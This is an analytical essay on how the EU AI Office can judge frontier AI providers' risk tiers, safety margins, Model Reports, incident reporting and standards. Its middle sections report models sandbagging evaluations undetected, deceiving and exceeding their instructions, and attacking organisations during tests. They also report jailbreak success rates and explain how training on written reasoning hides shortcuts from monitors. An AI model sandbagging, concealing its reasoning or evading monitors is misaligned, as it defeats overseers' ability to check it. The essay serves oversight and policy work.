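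Numerical safety margins have been hard to put into practice. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer, which meant roughly that developers could scale up training sixfold after a test before the model became dangerous. Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. In October 2024 it replaced the number with informal estimates, which was more honest than keeping a number nobody could support but left outsiders with less to check.

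### The argument for release, premise by premise

When a company launches a model in a dangerous field, its reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The tier is measurable.
2. The tier tracks the danger.
3. Testing found the model's real level.
4. The safeguards required at that level hold.
5. So the remaining risk is acceptable.

The first premise is weakest for the worst dangers, because no company can ethically test whether its model would help a team design, make and release a new pathogen. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* summarises a LessWrong post which argues that this biases companies towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. They need evidence about the whole process to conclude that it has, but only one missing or doubtful step to conclude that it hasn't. The post proposes adding warning levels below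 the threshold, based on things a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves people in an uplift study or how much its work needs correcting. The company would commit in advance to which results trigger more safeguards. This seems a good answer, but it relies more on the second premise, because time saved in an exercise is weak evidence about whether a model could help cause an epidemic.

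The amount of harm depends on a model's capabilities, but also on how many people use it, how well potential victims defend themselves and what the model tends to do unprompted. Heron at 15% could be a small problem with a hundred vetted customers and a large one with a hundred million users. Capability tiers are still useful because a model that can't carry out or assist an attack can't add much to the harm from it, and a company can test for that ability before the model has any users. This is a good reason to rely on a tier when a model falls well below it. When a model is close to the threshold, it could add enough harm that the company needs to estimate the harm as well.

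The safety margin is supposed to cover cases where testers accidentally underestimate a model's abilities. A margin based on past testing errors can't cover deliberate underperformance, because a model that is hiding an ability could be hiding any amount of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could strategically underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, and in other tests it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions, so these results are not evidence that Astra hid its abilities of its own accord.

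The better reply to doubts about the third premise is to stop requiring proof. When a company can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it can treat the model as if it has. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out depended on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models beyond a certain capability.

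The fourth premise is about safeguards, which rarely work every time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests with known kinds of tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once.

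OpenAI replies that refusals are only the first layer of defense, backed by automatic filters and later detection of abuse. If the filters catch 95% of what gets past the model, 0.4% of attempts succeed, and an attacker who tries ten times has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can also close an account after a few suspicious attempts. However, these figures hold only if the layers fail independently, and a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too. Testers should therefore attack all the layers together as well as one at a time.

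The biggest gap in the argument is probably that it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Without that, the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first four premises are true. A company may set the level too high, because it earns the revenue from a launch while other people bear most of the harm. Companies often answer that the benefits are large, or that stopping would achieve little while competitors carry on. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Its current policy no longer promises this, because Anthropic thinks a pause by careful developers could leave the least careful ones to set the pace of AI development.

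That worry is reasonable, but every company can make the same argument at once. If five developers each accept a risk because the other four are already creating it, nobody decides whether the total risk is acceptable. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, to approve the risk report. The Code is stricter. Measure 4.2 concerns the risks from the provider's own model and makes no exception for what rivals are doing, and Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits.

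### Identical results, opposite decisions

Suppose a rival company has a model called Kestrel. Kestrel and Heron each break into the simulated hospital on 6 of 40 attempts and fail all 50 attempts against a better-defended network. Both companies set their upper tier at a 20% success rate and halve it to 10% for safety. The companies differ only in which network they apply the tier to.

| | Heron's company | Kestrel's company |
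|---|---|---|
| Network that defines the upper tier | Ordinary hospital | Well-defended hospital |
| Nominal line | 20% | 20% |
| Line with safety margin | 10% | 10% |
| Result on that network | 15% | 0%, with a true rate of up to 5.8% still plausible |
| Decision | Delay until stronger safeguards are ready | Launch |

Each company has followed its own Framework, and a regulator who read only one of the two Model Reports would probably find it persuasive. Kestrel's company argues that gangs already get into badly defended hospitals without AI, so a model becomes dangerous when it can defeat good defences. Heron's company replies that many hospitals are badly defended, and that more gangs would attack them if attacks took less skill.

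The AI Office receives both Frameworks and both sets of results, so it can easily apply each company's tiers to the other's model. If this reverses the decisions, as it does here, the Office knows that the disagreement is about the tiers and can ask both companies to defend their choice of tiers. For Heron and Kestrel, the dispute depends on how many EU hospitals resemble the easier network, which people can find out.

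### Three decisions from autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for approved organisations. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

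The evidence on how much Mythos 5.2 helps with scientific work was mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from exercises in which people used the model on two scientific scenarios. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered or how novel an idea was.

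Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. He thought the improvement was modest and unlikely to have pushed the model over the threshold. But he wanted to know what result would have done so, and he wasn't convinced that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. He described the general approach as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes".

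His complaint seems right, even though the verdict was probably right too. At the same rate of growth, the time saved would rise to 27 days with the next model and 48 with the one after, and each step would look much like the last. Someone therefore has to write down beforehand how much time saved would be unacceptable. The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it used to refer to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that the May 2026 version replaced this with the test about substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, which a regulator could check by asking the company to assess an older model under both wordings.

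Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had reached the wrong answer on another threshold. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress. The second condition requires, among other things, that the overall rate of AI progress double, which is different from research work becoming twice as fast. In July, four months before applying this definition, the company also revised it to exclude cases in which AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. The assessment can therefore depend heavily on how the company defines the threshold.

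OpenAI reached the opposite decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability in its framework. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had given a model that level. A model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

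Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that test material might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser software component. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. It is still a matter of judgement how many such systems count as "many", but the UK's later network tests are consistent with the rating.

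OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical rating, after delaying parts of its development, strengthening its safeguards and restricting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Reaching a tier usually means that the provider needs better safeguards, including under the Code. The case for releasing Astra therefore rested almost entirely on the fourth premise. A figure for how often skilled attackers get past all the layers together would have been more useful to outsiders than another demonstration of how good the model is at hacking. If Critical is still the top level in OpenAI's framework, the Code would also require the company to define a higher tier for cyber offence, since Astra has reached this one.

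Later that month OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. People had expected the model to be much better at working without human assistance, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

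The decision is decent evidence that a company will give up a launch because of its own test results. It also shows the limits of capability tiers, since OpenAI objected to what the model tended to do. The announcement doesn't give an acceptable level of deception, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard or only looked bad compared with GPT-6 Astra.

A provider that shelves a launch still has duties under the Code, because the risks must also be acceptable during development and internal use. A company could keep using the shelved model to write its own software, where deception might do a lot of damage. Jain similarly said that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". But the Code ties the first Model Report to placing a model on the market, so the AI Office might never receive a report on a model that failed,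 even though such a report would reveal more about where a company's limits lie than several reports on models that passed.

### Who should set the limit

Under the Code, the provider sets its own limit on acceptable risk. It must say whether government input affects its decisions, and presumably it can say no. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision in ordinary cases.

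The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification rules for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable", which the accompanying guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Regulators derived that number from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one every 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that about a hundred different system failures could destroy an aircraft, so they limited the probability of each to one in a billion per flight hour.

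A public limit for AI could take a similar form. Suppose the EU decided that frontier models together may add no more than €1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, and that 20 such models were on the market. If the limit were divided equally, each model's share would be €50 million, and the cost of Heron's hospital attacks alone would exceed that. Equal shares would favour small providers over their larger rivals, but the EU could instead divide the total in proportion to each model's number of users.

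Nobody has done this, for good reasons. Aircraft designers had decades of accident records, and metal fatigue doesn't adapt to get around safety rules as criminals do. For biological weapons and loss of control, there is no record from which to derive a limit. Knowledge also changes quickly. Counting each numbered update after the version that took effect in February, Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and a public authority could hardly keep up with that.

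The questions that change quickly are mostly technical, such as which test to use and what score is worrying. The amount of harm society should tolerate changes slowly, and a company has no special expertise in deciding it. A public authority could therefore set the tolerable level of harm, in euros for cybercrime and in words for risks without usable figures. Each provider would then choose tiers and margins and show that they keep its models within that level. Aviation divides the work in roughly this way. Manufacturers do most of the calculations, and the regulator sets the limit and checks the calculations. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies agree on shared limits to capability.

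The AI Office could move in this direction without new legislation because, under the Code's preamble, signatories will interpret its safety chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. The Commission can already order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. In that sense a public limit exists, but a provider may not learn what it is until the Commission decides that a model has exceeded it. Publishing even a rough limit in advance would be fairer to providers and make weak Frameworks easier to challenge.

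### Forecasting the next tier

Safeguards take time to build, so a limit is of little use if a model reaches it before they are ready. Measure 1.1 therefore requires each Framework to estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions. If Heron's company expects its next model to reach a new tier in four months but needs six to build the safeguards for that tier, it knows about the two-month gap early enough to address it.

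A company's own forecast may be poor, or late in a way that suits the company. The Code allows providers to draw on aggregate forecasts and on estimates they produce together, but does not require them to pool their estimates. In March 2026, signatories discussed pooled forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions.

Pooling forecasts would need a common question, because "when will you reach your upper tier?" means something different at each company. A better question would be when any model will first break into a particular hardened network on half of its attempts. Suppose five providers answer 3, 5, 6, 9 and 24 months. The median is 6 months, and the provider that answered 24 should explain what it knows that the others don't. An independent organiser could collect the answers and publish only the combined result, since companies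 won't want to reveal their plans to rivals and competition law may restrict what they can share.

The forecasts would also need scoring afterwards. One common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A provider that gave a 20% chance of reaching a tier within six months, and then reached it, would score 0.64, while one that had said 80% would score 0.04. A single score means little, but if a provider is repeatedly surprised by its own models, that is evidence that its safety margins are too small, and the AI Office can ask it to widen them.

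## What a provider must report and how a regulator reads it

Heron's company has tested the model, added safeguards and decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. Commitment 7 of the Code requires it to explain that decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The Office didn't watch the testing, so this report is most of its evidence unless it has a reason to run its own tests.

### What goes into the report

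The text that Zacherl reproduces starts with a description of the model (Measure 7.1). The company explains how it built Heron, what Heron can do and tends to do, how people use it and how its versions differ. It also supplies the principles Heron should follow and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user input. Finally, the company must state whether it uses Heron to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If it uses Heron to grade the next model's tests, Heron's errors can end up in the next Model Report.

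Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and to describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It normally has to update the report when one of those conditions is met, which gives it a reason to keep the list short and vague. The Office can follow up on a specific condition, such as "if our monitoring misses more than 10% of test attackers in any month", but a vague one like "if the risk changes materially" commits the company to almost nothing.

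Measure 7.3 requires the company to provide all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities. The company must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model, so a reviewer can see how heavily the decision depends on the safeguards. It also describes the safeguards' limits and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

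For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. For Heron, these would be records of five of the 40 break-in attempts. Reading them is a good way to catch common faults. If a crashing tool had ruined 12 of the 40 attempts, five random records would include at least one ruined attempt 85% of the time. If it had ruined only 2, the chance would be 24%. Five samples are almost useless for finding rare behaviour. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs needs about 150 samples.

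The Office can ask for more samples, and signatories have agreed to provide them. It would be better still if the Office chose the samples itself, by asking for a numbered list of runs and picking the numbers. Otherwise, a company under pressure could keep drawing samples until it got five that raised no concerns.

Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over what they publish. If no independent outsider tested the model, the company must justify that. Measure 7.5 covers anything about the model that changes systemic risk more broadly, such as a new way to improve capabilities, much cheaper training, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

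### When the report is due, and what the public sees

Suppose Heron goes on sale on Monday 1 March 2027. The Office must have access to the report by that day, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version on 1 March and the full report up to 15 business days later, on 22 March. The interim version needs only the reasons for proceeding and the wider changes. For the first three weeks of sales, the Office may therefore have the company's reasons without the full test results. Guidance could call for a one-page table of results to be attached to every interim report.

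After launch, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include new tools, new kinds of use, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and better test methods. When the company itself changes the model, it must update the report before making the change. For example, it must finish a new assessment and a new report before giving customers a feature that lets Heron work unattended for days.

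A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will go on sale within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. Every update includes a changelog, and the company gives the Office access within five business days of confirming the update. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

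The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it only has to describe results and safeguards at a high level. An outside researcher might read that Heron "performed below our threshold" and never learn what the threshold was or how many attempts the testers made. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish go well beyond this minimum, but the Code doesn't require them to continue.

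The company must also keep records that the Office sees only on request. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after launch, and record the key decisions in its assessment.

### Taking a safety case apart

The Code requires a detailed justification but does not specify its form. Engineers in other fields often write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

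To write a safety case, a provider breaks one main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing them until each can be supported directly with evidence, such as a test result. A reviewer can then check each step of the argument separately. This is much harder with a 200-page collection of test results, which can be impressive without supporting the conclusion.

Suppose Heron's company claims in its Model Report that, with safeguards in place, Heron doesn't significantly increase the risk of extortion attacks on EU hospitals. A reviewer could take the claim apart like this, with invented figures:

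| Claim | Evidence | Missing link | Question to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron refuses to help attackers | It refused 392 of 400 requests (98%) | Testers asked openly, while a gang would disguise its requests or split them into harmless-looking pieces | What was the rate when skilled testers had two weeks to get around the refusals? |
| Monitoring stops attackers who get past the refusals | It flagged 19 of 20 test accounts (95%) | Flagging an account doesn't stop it | How long did it take to close each account, and how many had already broken in? |
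| Monitoring covers every customer | Contracts oblige resellers to pass on usage records | A contract doesn't prove that the records arrive | For your current models, what share of reseller traffic reached the monitoring system last month? |
| Only 0.1% of attacks get through | 2% × 5% | The 2% is a share of requests, and the 5% is a share of accounts | How many complete attacks succeeded when testers faced both safeguards at once? |

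The fourth problem is the most serious, because better figures for the other claims wouldn't fix it. An attacker can make hundreds of requests from one account, so multiplying the two percentages doesn't give a useful probability. The monitoring figure is also less certain than it looks, since 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%.

Suppose the company replies that it took six hours on average to close an account, and that Heron usually broke in within two. Monitoring would then do little to protect the first hospital a gang attacks, though it may protect later ones. The company could still argue for release, but it could claim only that monitoring limits repeat attacks, and it would need a new estimate of the harm. The reviewer would have learned this from four questions, without running the model.

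The weakness of a safety case is that its author already knows the conclusion and is looking for support. The list of conditions under which the justification would fail partly corrects this, because it makes the company think about how it might be wrong. A reviewer could also ask for the strongest objection anyone inside the company raised, and how the company answered it.

### Evidence from a model's reasoning

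Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies search this text for signs of deception or cheating. If Heron's reasoning never mentions misleading the testers, the company might cite that as evidence that Heron is honest. The strength of this evidence depends on how the company trained the reasoning.

Suppose the company accidentally penalised Heron during training for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Heron could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by no longer mentioning them. Say it took shortcuts on 100 of 1,000 tasks both before and after the mistake, but mentioned 90 of them before and only 40 after. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. This is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

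The Code partly covers this problem. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safeguards, including whether training has made bad behaviour harder to detect, and should report when a model's reasoning becomes less legible. But the Code doesn't explicitly require them to state whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning. Guidance should call for this statement whenever a provider relies on reasoning as evidence, whether the dependence was deliberate or accidental. The provider should also explain how it checked, because a provider that hasn't looked for accidental cases can honestly say it knows of none.

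A clean training record still wouldn't prove that the reasoning is complete. In this invented example, Heron's reasoning omitted one shortcut in ten even before the mistake.

### Monitoring after release

Some conditions that would undermine a justification can only appear after launch, so Measure 3.5 requires providers to keep gathering information about the model. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records. A provider that builds its own products on the model must monitor it there too. Signatories must also give outside evaluators access to the released model.

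Usage analysis was also a topic at the Signatory Taskforce's July 2026 meeting, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Usage analysis could help Heron's company estimate the number of attempted attacks, but raw counts can mislead. Suppose customers have 10 million sessions a month with Heron, and 100 of these are attempts to attack someone. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other sessions, will flag about 1,090 sessions, of which only 90 are real attacks. If the company reported every flagged session as an attack, it would overstate the problem about elevenfold. If it reported only confirmed attacks, that count might depend on how many flagged sessions its staff had time to read. The Office therefore needs to know how many sessions were flagged, how many of those were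 read, and how many were confirmed as attacks.

A provider whose model anyone can download and run has no such records for most users. It has to rely more on forums, malware and reports from other people, and it should state in its Model Report how much less it can see.

The Taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which providers may use to justify proceeding when competitors release potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office said that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A provider that relies on one should name the competing model in its reasons for proceeding and monitor whether that model stays on the market. Otherwise the provider may keep citing the risk from a model that is no longer available.

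### Serious incidents

When a model contributes to serious harm, directly or indirectly, Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report to the AI Office:

| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
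| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that.

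The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic discovered one of its four testing incidents in August 2026, although it had happened in January, and under the Code's wording a five-day deadline would have begun in August. The first report must include the date of the incident, so the Office can compare it with the date of discovery and treat a gap of several months as evidence about the company's monitoring. Near misses have no reporting deadline, though a company may have to update its Model Report after a near miss.

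Outsiders also struggle to tell whether the system is working. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the post. The Office could settle such disputes by publishing the date it received each notification, even if it keeps the contents confidential.

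### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but didn't name any. She said the Commission hadn't written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

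The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get, what happens to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine.

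In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, thinks the documents were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler infers that the Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and carry systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

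In October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). A complete Model Report should already answer much of what the Office asked about security and outside evaluators, so the requests suggest that some reports were missing, thin or out of date, although some recipients may never have signed the Code.

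By then, much of the Office's attention was on the incidents in which models had attacked real organisations during tests. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. The requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

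In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has publicly said only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

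Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Coverage may depend on which models were running, since the exemption is much harder to invoke for a model that was already on the market. The Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the exemption applies, the Office may have little power over some of the most informative incidents it hears about.

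### A public list of judgement calls

Some of the most important choices in a Model Report look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose that in 40 attempts Heron breaks in 6 times, refuses 10 times and fails 24 times. Its score is 15% if refusals count as failures, 20% if testers leave them out, and 40% under OpenAI's rule. Heron's upper tier nominally starts at 20%, so the way testers count refusals can decide whether Heron reaches it.

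Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where providers must make such choices. Providers would state what they chose at each point and why. The Office could then see which companies regularly make unusual choices, without prescribing the answers. Martino Lena's other examples are OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

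The proposal would have exposed the disagreement between the makers of Heron and Kestrel, who applied the same tier to different hospital networks. It also wouldn't need new law. Martino Lena wants the change made in the next revision of the Code, but the Office could start sooner. Signatories already have to keep track of their key decisions and justify their choice of methods. The Office can ask for both, but it lacks a common set of headings.

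The line between value judgements and technical questions is less clear than the proposal suggests, though. Testers can largely resolve refusals by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but a company that treats refusals as a "judgement call" might feel excused from running that test. Providers could also fill dozens of entries with standard phrases. The Office would do better to begin with perhaps ten choices that can change a model's tier, and ask for the result under the main alternative to each. For Heron's refusals, the entry would be three percentages and a sentence of explanation.

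### The danger of paperwork

Long reports can give everyone the impression that somebody has checked the risk. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as form-filling, and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

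AI companies could easily make the same mistake. A team that writes a new report every six months will copy much of the previous one, and engineers who write reports have less time for testing. The Office may also be unable to check whether the reports are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

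Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written by people who know the system. The Code allows some of this, since companies can refer to earlier documents and needn't repeat assessments that are still valid. The AI Office could go further by dropping any item it hasn't used in a year of reviews. It should keep the random samples, the conditions for failure and the changelog even if it drops many other items, because a reviewer can use them without reading the whole report. Companies will probably also write better reports if they expect specific questions about them, and the Office's verdict on the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that its staff read such documents.

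## Which methods can be standardised

The makers of Heron and Kestrel reached opposite decisions because they applied the same 20% tier to different hospital networks. A common test would have prevented that. A shared test is only one of the things "standardisation" can mean, though, and a regulator with few staff may get more from simpler ones:

| Common element | What a small regulator gains | How long it lasts | Who could set it |
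|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, such as what counts as an "attempt" | Staff can read two reports without first working out what each company means | Many years | The AI Office, or public testing institutes together |
| Report format | Staff find the same figure in the same place, and notice when it's missing | Several years, with small changes | The AI Office |
| Test protocol, meaning rules for running one type of test | A difference between two scores is more likely to reflect the models | A year or two | Public testing institutes, and later a standards body |
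| Fixed benchmark, meaning the same questions or tasks for everyone | Staff can rank models | Often less than a year for the most advanced models | Researchers, testing companies or public institutes |
| Threshold | Staff can check every result against one limit | Years for the tolerable harm, months for the test score attached to it | A public authority |

The lifetimes are rough guesses, but their order seems fairly reliable. Shared terms take the least effort to standardise. Heron's score ranged from 15% to 40% depending on how testers counted refusals, so a common definition of "success" would prevent a lot of confusion. The Office could start with the terminology in the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes to which the EU belongs.

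In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a report format that keeps each test's own score and also places it in a band from 0 to 4. Every score comes with a range of uncertainty. If no suitable test exists, the report shows "not applicable" instead of a zero. Results for safety, fairness and six other qualities stay separate, so a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another. They have not yet tried the framework in practice. The separate results and the "not applicable" rule seem worth copying. The bands need more care, because each one contains a hidden threshold that somebody had to choose. In this framework, for example, a model that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets the lowest safety band whatever its other results.

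A protocol specifies how many attempts to make, which tools and how much time to allow, and what to record. It does not specify the target, so once every model can beat a particular network, testers can replace that network without rewriting the protocol. A common threshold, however, depends on a common test, as the case of Heron and Kestrel shows.

### The Code, European standards and international standards

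The Code sets some common terms and report contents, but it isn't a standard in the legal sense. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, point out that a 2012 regulation governs standards, but no EU legislation governs how the Commission develops codes of practice. The Commission therefore has much discretion. It can probably revise a code faster than a standard, but outsiders have fewer guarantees about the process.

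According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a *harmonised European standard* starts with a request from the Commission to the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Their experts write the text. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks only after this reference is published.

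Because that presumption puts the burden of proof on the authorities, standardising too early could leave the small AI Office worse off than having no standard. If a standard for frontier models named a weak cyber test, a provider could pass it and the Office would have to prove that the assessment was inadequate. Under the Code, the Office can simply ask for a better test.

An *international standard*, from a body such as ISO, has no such effect in the EU unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission accepts it. For example, the Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, didn't match the AI Act, and it asked for a separate European standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management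 system for EU AI Act*. International standards also tend to cover how a company organises its work, and Raza and colleagues found that they don't typically prescribe a common set of measurements.

None of this work covers frontier models yet. The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management and human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. Those standards are late, and in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The Commission has put off work on standards for general-purpose models and wants to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

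Torchio and Goodger expected the high-risk standards to take up to three years. If the Commission asked for standards on frontier models in January 2027 and the work took the full three years, the standards would arrive in early 2030. Definitions and rules for reporting uncertainty could still be useful by then, but a list of benchmarks would not.

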